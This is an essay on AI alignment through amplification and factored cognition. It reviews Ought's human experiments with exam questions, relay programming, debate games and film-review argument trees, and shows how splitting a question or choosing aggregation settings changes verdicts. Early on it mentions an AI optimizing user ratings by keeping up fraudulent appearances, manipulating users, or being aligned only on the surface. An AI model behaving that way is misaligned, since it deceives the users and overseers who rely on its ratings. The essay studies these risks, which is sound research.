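# How framing and splitting a question changes decomposed human judgments

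## Amplification and the question it leaves open

Amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks whose results no single person can check. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, hands these to assistants (other people, or AI models that imitate people) and combines the replies into an answer. Developers then train an AI system to give the answers that this assisted person would give. Paul Christiano published early versions of the idea in the mid-2010s, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned it into a working training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

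Amplification is meant for questions to which nobody has a list of correct answers, so the assisted person's answer has to define what a good answer is. But people are sensitive to wording, and most interesting questions can reasonably be split in more than one way. If the answer changes with the wording or the split, it is unclear whether training aims at one target, many incompatible ones, or a range of acceptable answers.

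### Where human ratings stop working

Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on human ratings. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up in which a person types a request, the model writes two responses, and the person picks the more helpful and honest one. A second model, the preference model, learns from many of these picks to predict which response people will prefer. Its predictions can then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the assistant tries out responses and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

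This training depends on a person being able to pick the better of two attempts. People can do that when they asked for a shorter version of their own letter, but mostly cannot when they asked for an economic policy or a plan to secure a large network of computers. Christiano and colleagues describe such tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the material to judge how well an AI system performed them. We could learn something about a policy from several years of economic growth, but feedback that slow is of little use for training.

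The rater will still pick the response that looks better, so training pushes the system towards looking good. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction. It may track long-term benefit to society fairly well as long as nothing is optimizing for it, but a system that maximizes it may "maintain fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings. (This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Hiring more raters would average out their individual mistakes, but it wouldn't fix a flaw that none of them can see. In 2018 this was mostly an argument about what stronger systems would do. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a report on an assistant that developers had trained on ratings, raises the related worry that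 the techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that could still emerge in subtler contexts.

### How amplification replaces the rater's verdict

*Factored Cognition* explains amplification with a thought experiment. It was published by Ought, a non-profit research group that tried the approach out on people. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but far too little for a question in an unfamiliar field of physics. Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that you see their replies at once. This is a one-step amplification of you. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, you have 10,100 assistants, each working for at most 15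 minutes.

In the training method, an AI system (X) takes the place of the copies and works with a human (H). H receives a question and asks X a fixed number of useful subquestions, reading each answer before thinking of the next, then answers the original question. X learns to predict that final answer directly from the question. At the start X replies at random, so H has to work without help, and X learns to copy what H can do alone. Once X can give those simple answers, H can use them to handle slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. H and X together should stay slightly ahead of X alone as X keeps improving toward their level. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate H's choices and produces X's training data.

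Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the human's place, and the researchers state plainly that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. They also point out that X discards the tree of subquestions after training and may reach its answers by a quite different route, which leaves only the split's effect on the answers.

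The idealized end point of the process is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an unlimited tree. Nobody could build this, but Christiano offered it as a definition, the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

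Factored cognition is the broader term for doing complex thinking through many small contributions from people who each see little of the whole. People can split up the work of producing an answer, which is called factored generation, or of judging an answer that someone else produced, which is called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives an example of the same task in both forms. A participant in factored generation might list all the nouns in a sentence, while an evaluator would decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question of what the nouns are. Evaluation is often easier than generation, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one. It also lets developers use answers from any expert or AI system, whatever method produced them.

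A choice between two designs for a public transit system, which Christiano and colleagues work through at length, gives a small tree:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of users does each serve well or badly?
    - How many people would use each?
  - Which costs less?
    - What would construction cost?
    - What would maintenance cost?
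  - What could go wrong with each?

A tree like this, together with a rule for combining the answers, is a decomposition. A question's framing is the wording and context in which it reaches the person answering it. Someone who wants to defend a particular answer can recast the tree as an argument, with a root claim at the top (say, that the first design is better), subclaims beneath it, and evidence beneath those. Ought (2020) built such trees about film reviews, with quotations from the review as evidence, and had participants judge each link without seeing the others. The results were mixed. One person's verdict on one link is a step judgment. Under the experiment's combining rule, a root claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

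### What becomes of "helpful"

The best-known standard for AI assistants is that they be helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues chose these words because they are memorable and seem to capture most of what people want from an assistant, though they grant that the criteria are subtle and ambiguous. They describe a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear, concise attempt at the task or question, asks for missing details, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as when someone who wants to build a website in assembly language may need a different plan. More formally, they define it as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether interests mean actual preferences, idealized preferences or wellbeing, how to combine the interests of several people, and how many different assistants could count as maximally aligned.

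Amplification can't be checked as a measure of helpfulness in this sense, because there is no outside measure to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues remark that if there were an outside measure of quality, nobody would need a human to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. Without one, "we can use this kind of decomposition to define the task." The objective is then set by which subquestions the human asks and how the human weighs the replies, and the weighing usually involves value judgments as well as facts. Amplification therefore replaces "best interests" with a new definition, in which the helpful answer is the one that the assisted person arrives at. Those answers are the training target, whether or not the system learns to give them.

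For some questions the change of definition is harmless. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5019. One person might split it into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and another into 351 × 5000 and 351 × 19. If neither makes a mistake, both get 1,761,669. The laws of arithmetic guarantee that every correct split leads to the same number, but no comparable law guarantees this for the question about the transit system.

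### Two jobs and one set of scores

Suppose someone has two job offers, A and B, and wants to know which is better. One assistant scores both jobs out of ten for pay and gives A a 9 and B a 5. Another scores them for daily life and gives A a 4 and B a 7. The combining rule averages each job's scores, so A wins by 6.5 to 6.0.

Now suppose the person had split "daily life" into commute and hours. The assistants judge both just as they judged daily life, so A gets a 4 on each and B gets a 7 on each. Each option's average now includes three scores, and B's is higher.

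| Split | Job A | Job B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay; daily life | (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5 | (5 + 7) / 2 = 6.0 | A |
| Pay; commute; hours | (9 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 5.67 | (5 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 6.33 | B |

Pay's share of the total weight fell from a half to a third, though no score changed and nobody decided that pay should matter less. If pay has weight *w* and everything else has 1 − *w*, A's lead is 4*w* − 3(1 − *w*), or 7*w* − 3, so A wins only when *w* is above 3/7, about 43 percent. The drop to a third takes pay below that threshold, so A loses.

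An obvious repair is to average commute and hours first, then average the result with pay. This restores A's lead, 6.5 to 6.0. But the grouping now sets the weights, and the grouping is also a choice. Hours belong with pay at least as naturally as with the commute, since both are terms of the contract. With the same scores and the repaired rule, A then averages 5.25 (6.5 on the contract and 4 on the commute) and B averages 6.5 (6 and 7), so B wins again.

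Amplification does not require a plain average. The human decides how to combine the replies, and a careful one might notice that the three-part list counts daily life twice. The example shows that identical step judgments can support opposite verdicts, but it would take experiments to find out how often people notice and correct for the double counting.

A split can change the question being answered as well as the weights. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* splits the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into what the user's values are and which action is best according to those values. This sensible-looking split produces an action optimized for an approximate model of the user's values, which could be wrong. Neither part addresses the original question of what the user wants done.

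### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that amplification gives "the" answer to a question could mean three things. In this section, "the procedure" means everything that is settled before a decomposed judgment starts: who the judges are, how long they have, how much they may read, their instructions, the rules for wording what they see, and the rule for combining their judgments.

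Uniqueness is the claim that a fixed procedure determines exactly one answer to each question. The job example satisfies it, since a given list of scores has only one average. HCH nearly satisfies it. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Rafael Harth observes that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the time each copy has to think, so uniqueness makes sense only once both are fixed. Even then, as Christiano concedes in the same discussion, it can fail where chains of subquestions never reach a question that someone answers unaided.

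Agreement across procedures is the claim that different reasonable procedures give the same answer to the same question. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay on the same idea, includes the case of a four-year-old whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. Disagreement in a case like that wouldn't count against amplification, because the procedure isn't a reasonable one. The disagreement between the two-part and three-part splits of the job question is harder to dismiss, because both splits are sensible.

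Invariance to rewording means that a procedure gives the same answer to two questions with the same meaning but different wording. It differs from agreement across procedures because the procedure stays fixed and only the wording changes.

A procedure can pass the test of uniqueness and fail the other two. For example, the instructions might be to give each consideration mentioned in the question to a separate assistant, then average the scores. The answer could then be A for "Which job is better, given pay and daily life?" and B for "Which job is better, given pay, commute and hours?", even if commute and hours are all there is to daily life and the two questions therefore mean the same thing. Each wording still has exactly one answer, which the same judges with the same scores would reach every time. Rewriting every question into a standard list of considerations would make the answers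 to these two wordings agree, but a second team with a different standard list could still get the opposite result. A proof that HCH has exactly one answer to every question would therefore not show that two sensible teams, each building its own approximation, would be training towards the same thing.

How to interpret this is disputed. One position is that amplification has a single target, the judgment people would reach with enough time and help, and that disagreement between ways of splitting a question is error that further work would remove. A less comfortable position is that every choice of procedure defines a different target, so whoever picks the judges, the wording and the combining rule in effect picks the answers. Helpfulness may also not require a unique target, and an assistant may do well enough if its answers stay within an acceptable range.

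## What Ought's experiments from 2018 to 2020 tested and found

All three positions must fit the same small body of evidence. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tested factored cognition with people in every role, including the roles that amplification would eventually give to AI systems.

Ought mainly wanted to find out whether people who each see a small part of the material can reach the answer that someone who has seen all of it would give. It did not set out to compare two ways of splitting the same question, but the experiments are relevant to that comparison because they showed that several things can change a decomposed verdict while the question stays the same.

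### Exam questions and relay programming

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The software showed each participant one question or subquestion at a time, usually with 90 seconds to answer it or split it further. Questions that would take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few of the ones they attempted.

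In these sessions, Ought mostly learned how to run such experiments. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought began to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write (to 400 characters, for example). Participants had no settled norms even on simple matters, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a subquestion or return some of it. To save time, Ought added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered the less interesting subquestions directly so that the group could work on the parts where splitting might fail. Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition itself, except that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected that participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time.

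The other 2018 experiment was a relay in which programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, each leaving notes and code for the next player. Ought reported that by December, 98 people had signed up, made 281 attempts on 40 problems, and solved four of the problems.

This result is hard to interpret, though it looks bad for splitting. The 281 turns averaged about seven per problem across 40 problems, or 70 minutes of work each, while a single player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Ought pointed out that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and that people usually took several attempts to learn to make the next player's work easier instead of trying to advance the solution themselves. Ought did not rigorously compare the relays with people working alone. The individual relays are more informative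 than the total. The longest passed through 41 players, and a one-line bug persisted to the last player because ten minutes was too short to find it in code written by strangers. One player recalled spending whole turns reading ten-page documents, and made the most progress when someone had left a small task that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

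### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Another reason was that producing an answer to any interesting question took an enormous number of small contributions. Ought could reduce the work by letting oracles, experts who supply answers, handle whole branches of the tree of subquestions. An adversary, who wins by finding a place where splitting fails, could choose which branches to expand. But this arrangement is already close to factored evaluation.

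The other consideration was training. If people produce good answers in pieces, an AI system can learn to imitate them. When the imitation is imperfect, training also requires a way to tell which attempts are better, and demonstrations alone don't provide one. Factored evaluation compares the attempts, and Ought could use its verdicts as a reward.

### A judge who may read 650 characters

Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains factored evaluation with a decision about laser eye surgery. Two experts disagree about whether you should have the operation, and you can't tell which of them is right. But you can read ten Reddit posts about the surgery and check which of two experts has correctly listed the concerns in them. Once you can trust an answer about those concerns, and a similar one about the latest clinical trial, you can better judge answers to the harder question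 of which factors to consider. With a good list of factors, you can start to judge the original answers.

To test this on people, Ought needed a judge who knew much less than the experts, so it had the experts read a text that it kept from the judge. It also chose questions that have right and wrong answers, and left for later questions about what people should do, or would like to do given their preferences. This makes the results easier to score but less relevant to amplification's hardest cases. Everybody can agree that a judge has misreported what a reviewer thought of an album, but they may not be able to agree that a judge has chosen the wrong transit system.

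In the game that Ought ran in 2019, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer. One expert was honest, and the other was trying to get a plausible but wrong answer accepted. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review, and could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new contest under the same rules, in which the experts gave competing answers and a different judge chose between them. Eventually a judge had to decide without asking more questions. The experts could argue as they liked, but they could not lie about what the review said or where in the text a quotation came from.

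Ought had expected players to gradually discover good strategies for what to ask if they had clear rules and feedback. Players found some tactics, but many exploited the particular rules of the game or the conventions of Pitchfork reviews and wouldn't have worked on other questions. Both players and Ought's own staff found it hard to invent good general strategies. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem for a concentrated period.

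The strategies that people wrote down split the same evaluation in several sensible ways. A judge could divide each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each. The judge could also ask both experts for probabilities and for the aspects of each answer most likely to mislead. William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, and Paul Christiano suggested always asking the experts which procedure the judge should use and then following it. The experts would then choose the split, but because one of them is malicious, the judge would have to find out which of two proposed procedures was the honest one. In a fourth strategy, the experts would start by writing out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, and the two arguments would then be checked. Ought thought that each strategy had promising elements but that none was sufficient. It did not report whether judges using different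 strategies on the same review would have picked the same answer.

The trees also grew too large to manage again. A judge who asks all six questions starts six new contests, and if every judge below does the same, the next two levels have 36 and 216. Real judges asked fewer questions, but in an extreme case that Ought describes, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the judge at the top still had no basis for a decision. Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to follow a single path down the tree and concede the rest to each other. This makes the work manageable, but the verdict depends heavily on the one path the experts chose.

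At the end of this period, Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and one such mistake could be enough for the malicious expert to win. Ought therefore planned to give each subtask to several people and combine their votes, devise the strategies itself, and start again with much smaller trees.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

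The study Ought published in January 2020 followed this plan. An expert wrote out the entire argument in advance. Judges no longer asked questions and only had to say whether the argument's steps were sound.

For each trial, an expert on Ought's staff read a complete film review by the American critic Roger Ebert. The expert wrote a root claim about the review that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, using quotations from the review as evidence. A different expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

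Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the expert put subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, and different steps went to different judges. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Nobody who judged a step had read the review.

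Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. Of the 49 root claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. Trees at depth 2 averaged 4.2 steps, with about 7.5 judgments per step. The three depths had 2,722 judgments in total.

Turning the judgments into a verdict took three decisions:

- A percentile reduces the judgments on a step to one number. If four people give a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent. A low percentile gives more power to the most sceptical judges.
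- A threshold decides whether that number is high enough for the step to pass.
- The weakest-link rule, under which a single failed step sinks the root claim, turns the results for the steps into a verdict. A longer argument therefore has more chances to fail.

Participants could not tell true claims from false ones by reading the claims alone. At depth 0 the median judgment was 50 percent for both, and when Ought made participants guess, they guessed correctly on 20 of the 51. Showing them evidence helped somewhat. At depth 2, Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments on each step. This value was below 25 percent for at least one step in nine trees for false claims, but in only one tree for a true claim. So judges who had never seen the review could sometimes find the bad step in an argument for a false claim.

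Ought was most concerned to avoid accepting false claims. For each depth it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least four in five acceptances correct. The results were:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
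| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims, true and false, that received the right verdict. The figures are modest, since rejecting every claim would score 0.51, and even at depth 2 the judges' combined verdict was wrong on 14 of the 24 true claims. They are also inflated, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand based on past work, but the new set-up differed too much from that work for the threshold to be useful.

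### The same judgments under different settings

Ought plotted every judgment on each of the 207 steps at depth 2 and found that people who had read the same few sentences often gave widely different probabilities. This disagreement made the settings matter more. The judges leaned towards believing what they read, and the mean probability was above 50 percent for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false. Some true claims seemed obvious to every judge, but none of the false claims struck them all as obviously false.

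When judges disagree this much, the percentile and threshold do a lot of the deciding. Ought gives three settings for the same depth-2 judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 0.55 |

No judge changed their mind between the rows. The top and bottom settings both result in ten accepted claims, but nine are true under the top setting and only six under the bottom one.

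Suppose, as a made-up example, that four judges give one step 20, 80, 90 and 95 percent, and another step 35, 40, 60 and 80 percent. At the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29 percent, the first step fails because one judge doubted it, while the second passes because nobody doubted it strongly. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, the first step scores 65 and passes, while the second scores about 39 and fails. The 1st percentile favors steps that nobody finds absurd, and the 25th favors steps that most people find convincing. Both are reasonable standards, and we can tell which works better on the film reviews only because an expert had read the whole text and could say which claims were true.

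The setting that did best at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is practically the lowest judgment, so a tree failed if almost any of its roughly 32 judgments was below 23 percent. The verdict therefore depended on how many people judged each step, since an extra judgment can lower the minimum but never raise it. Some steps had exactly four judgments and others had more, partly because Ought wanted to give participants a steady supply of work.

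Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough to participants, and suggested trying something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. That may be right, but the judges may also have understood the task and disagreed about how much a suggestive quotation proves. The results are consistent with both explanations. The difference matters for amplification because better instructions would remove the disagreement only if the task was unclear.

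### Quotations that mislead out of context

Ought also reviewed each wrong verdict, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. It counted nine false claims the procedure accepted (the rates in the table imply eight) and 12 true claims it rejected.

One of the false claims was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who saw only these words could easily picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would know this from clues such as one activist being a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through the text, and the expert writing the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters.

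Ought describes the general pattern in terms of probabilities: the probability of the claim can be above 0.6 given the quotation alone, but below 0.1 given both the quotation and the full review. A judge who sees only the quotation and answers "probably true" has made no mistake in reasoning. The error comes from what the expert chose to show the judge, so better judges or more of them would not have removed it. This is the clearest case in Ought's work of framing producing a wrong verdict.

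A false root claim could also pass because judges missed a gap between it and its subclaims. In one tree the root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discusses the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and its politically charged reception, and that the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. These subclaims don't establish the root claim, though they sound as if they do. The reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim tied the excitement to the politics. Judges didn't notice the gap, and it couldn't be pointed out in the rebuttal because the review never says that the reviewer was excited about something else. Ought found overlooked gaps of this kind in eight of the nine false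 claims that passed.

True claims failed for other reasons. Sometimes the evidence was too spread out to quote. One paragraph in a review describes a decent woman's small humiliations: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does. In other cases the argument was flawed. Ought concluded that the expert's mistakes in writing the claim or subclaims, or in choosing quotations, contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. In three trees, for example, the expert made an intermediate claim more specific than necessary.

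This suggests that the verdict depended on how the claim was split. If a true claim failed because its subclaims were badly chosen, a tree with better subclaims might have passed with the same review and judges. But Ought attributed such failures to the subclaims after reading the trees, and did not rebuild the trees and try again.

### No claim went through two independent splits

Ought's experiments did not directly test whether verdicts agree across decomposition procedures or stay the same when a claim is reworded. Testing the first would require two experts to build trees for the same claim independently, so that their verdicts could be compared, and Ought never did this. In the film-review study, the expert who wrote a claim also built its tree, and was told to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support well. Ought also never worded a claim in two ways to see whether the judges would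 treat both versions alike.

The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 comes closest to such a test, because judges saw the same root claim with and without a layer of subclaims. Ought says its results do not show whether the two differ significantly. The verdict was right on 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2.

Two procedures can be equally accurate and still disagree about particular claims, so this result doesn't show that the split makes no difference. The judges' combined verdict was to accept 11 claims at each depth, but the published totals don't show how many of those claims were the same. The two lists could be almost identical, or they could have no claim in common, in which case the two versions gave opposite verdicts on 22 claims. Ought released all the trees and judgments, so the overlap can be counted, but the count would be hard to interpret because so much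 else changed along with the depth. The percentile and threshold were different. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations. Each participant saw only one version of a given tree, so different people judged the two versions, and Ought adjusted the instructions slightly while it was collecting data.

The judges weren't perfectly isolated either, because the pool was so small that many people judged more than one step of the same tree. Ought avoided this where it could, asked participants whether something they had already seen might have influenced them, and discarded their judgments if so.

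The study shows that the verdict can change with the people who judge, with the percentile and threshold, and with how much of the text the judge sees. All of these are part of the procedure, and two teams evaluating arguments one step at a time could easily choose them differently. It is therefore plausible that verdicts also depend on the split, though this is an inference.

In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) presented the study as a way to learn whether amplification and related approaches are viable. In a later comment on it, the researcher Wei Dai said that the results were not very conclusive and asked whether more were coming. By then Ought had turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that divides questions about scientific papers into smaller ones.

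Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, explained the change of direction in an online Q&A (AMA) that Ought held in August 2022. He recalled that choosing a task for the early experiments, such as judging essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, had felt about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether splitting had failed or they should have picked a simpler task. He wrote that the findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and he doubted that they would hold for real uses.

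Stuhlmüller was comparing different kinds of task in this remark. It doesn't show that a method gives different answers to the same question, only that a method can work on exam questions and fail on film reviews. But he seems to have suspected that design details mattered more generally. In another comment, he wondered how much the disappointing results of some debate experiments came from giving judges so little to read, and how much came from "relatively contingent design choices" about how people interacted with the models.

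### Does splitting lose what the answer needs?

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Ought's relay experiment had failed, as anyone with experience of ordinary companies should have expected. He called the argument a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered view was kinder. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless. According to the participant, players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn.

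Wentworth thinks people are bad at splitting most intellectual work because the person who hands over a piece can't convey everything that matters. For example, a business owner knows what a contract is for, and a lawyer knows contract law. Even though both want a good result, Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law. An engineer who joined the discussion gave an example from product design, where the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm. Someone whose subquestion was only about the laser would never find that solution.

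If this is right, it could affect the answers as well as efficiency. Each way of splitting a question would leave out something different, so the resulting answers could disagree even if everyone handled their own piece perfectly.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that he had predicted the relay result in writing before anyone played. He had guessed that ten-minute turns would make one of the harder puzzles take more than fifty times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He also thought that an easier puzzle might end with the fifth player ignoring the notes and working out the answer alone. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He attributed the outcome to the very short turns and to the players being strangers with no practised way of working together, and it did not make him give up on amplification.

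Shah pointed to several differences between amplification and a company. Copies of a single AI system would have less reason for office politics than employees, who often have aims of their own. Developers need to teach a working method to a model only once, rather than to every employee, so they can use a much more sophisticated one. Amplification could also be far larger, since after 100 rounds with two subquestions each, the tree of subquestions would stand in for about 2^100 workers. Wentworth accepted the point about working methods, but said the method should then be central to the proposal and people should be testing it now. The scale did not persuade him, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

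The relay can't settle this because it combined short turns, unpractised strangers and improvised notes. It also passed work along a line, while amplification sends separate questions down a tree. Ought's later work is more useful because it removed some of the conditions that Shah objected to. The 2019 players had months to develop a method and didn't find a reliable one. The 2020 judges used a method designed for them and had no notes to catch up on, but the results were still mixed.

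Those judges were different people, though, and copies of one person would presumably disagree with each other much less. Their verdicts would be steadier but not necessarily better. If the person being copied tends to trust a suggestive quotation, the judge at every step in every tree will too, so the choice of person matters a great deal. Copying would not help with the claim about the high-school activists, since each copy would read the same two lines about kids and brats. For that problem, Ought suggested letting experts use rebuttals to make claims in their own words and give evidence for them, so that an expert could tell the judge that the activists are adults. Ought had not yet tried this when it published the study.

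## The view that amplification has one target and disagreement is error

Ought's mixed results leave room for the view that amplification has a single target. On this view, if two ways of splitting a question lead to different verdicts, somebody made a mistake, perhaps by counting a consideration twice or stopping too soon. Skill, practice, repeated judgments and deeper trees should make such mistakes rarer, so the verdicts should converge. The wide spread among Ought's judges would then be mostly noise.

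Christiano gave this position its most careful form. Part of it can be proved, though the proof covers less than the position needs.

### An oracle that returns your own considered judgment

In an earlier account, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano starts by observing that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. The length of a flight depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on each crew member. Ideally you would know the answer to every related question before you tackled the original one.

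Suppose you have a few days and a computer to answer a question. You can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. You can also type any other question into an oracle, which immediately returns your considered judgment about it, meaning what you would have written if you had spent the same few days on that question with the same oracle. HCH has the same structure, with Hugh in your place and his question-answering machine as the oracle.

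Such an oracle would let you do things that no unaided person can. If you can reliably tell which of two designs is better, you can use the oracle to find the best of all possible designs. You can also carry out an enormous calculation by doing one step and asking the oracle for the result of the rest. Christiano thought someone working this way could arrive at physical theories as good as today's.

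You can also ask the oracle how to approach the question, what you have overlooked, and what is wrong with your planned method. This is the best reply to the worry about splitting, because you can question the split itself instead of letting the first one that came to mind determine the answer. For example, someone who had divided a job's "daily life" into commute and hours could ask whether the longer list gives daily life too much weight, and correct for it.

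Real systems could only approximate the ideal. In the later post on HCH, paulfchristiano lists three ways to do this: an algorithm that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm, a reinforcement learner trained to produce answers the assisted person will rate highly, and a prediction market on what the person will say. At best, each would be as capable as its underlying technology and faithful to the person's enlightened judgment. Christiano did not know whether to expect either property. He noted that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

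### Why there is one answer when every chain ends

Write *f*(*q*) for the machine's answer to a question *q*, and *H*(*q*, *f*) for the answer Hugh writes when he can consult the machine *f*. The machine has to answer exactly as Hugh would, so for every question

*f*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *f*).

Since *f* appears on both sides, the equation could have one solution, several or none. It has exactly one if every chain of subquestions ends. A chain starts with a question, continues with a subquestion that Hugh might ask while answering it, then with one he might ask while answering that, and so on. ("Might" covers every reply the machine could give, because Hugh can choose his next subquestion in the light of the last reply.)

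Christiano limits each question to a file of at most one gigabyte, so the number of possible questions is finite, and a chain can only go on forever by returning to a question it has already passed through. If no chain does this, every question has a depth, which is the number of steps in the longest chain below it. The proof is by induction on depth:

- At depth 0, Hugh asks the machine nothing. His unaided answer is therefore the only possible value of *f*(*q*).
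- Now take a question of depth *n*, and suppose that *f* has only one possible value for every question of smaller depth. Hugh's first subquestion has smaller depth, so the machine has only one possible reply. That reply determines his second subquestion, which also has only one possible reply. This continues until Hugh writes his answer, so *f*(*q*) has only one possible value too.

The proof assumes that Hugh always does the same thing given the same question and replies. Christiano builds this into the definition by holding the person and the surroundings fixed, as if "it's the same two days unfolding over and over again" with only the question and the oracle's replies changing. If Hugh sometimes acts at random, the proof still applies to the probability of each answer.

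In chess, for example, Hugh can find out whether White can force a win from some position by asking the machine about the position after each possible move. He answers directly when the position is checkmate. If he also keeps track of draws so that every chain of questions ends, his answers are correct for the final positions, then for the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the opening. Hugh needs to know only the rules and this procedure to judge the game perfectly.

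### Loops with many solutions or none

Without the condition on chains, the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose that when Hugh is asked "Is job A better than job B?", he asks the machine "Is job B worse than job A?" and repeats its reply, and that he does the reverse when he gets the second question. The equation then requires only that the two answers match, so they could both be "yes" or both be "no". A loop like this could arise in chess, where positions can repeat. If Hugh didn't notice the repetition, the machine could give the positions in the loop any value, even though the correct value is a draw.

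The equation can also have no solution. Suppose Hugh gets the question "Will the machine answer no to this question?", asks the machine, and writes the opposite of its reply. The machine must then answer yes if it answers no, and no if it answers yes.

Random answers solve this second problem. If the machine says yes with probability *p*, Hugh says yes with probability 1 − *p*, so the two match when *p* is one half. Christiano points out that a solution always exists once answers can be random. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a solid ball (or a shape you can smoothly deform into one) to itself leaves at least one point in place. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of such points. Random answers make the problem worse for the two questions about the jobs, because any probability from 0 to 1 is then a solution if both questions share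 it.

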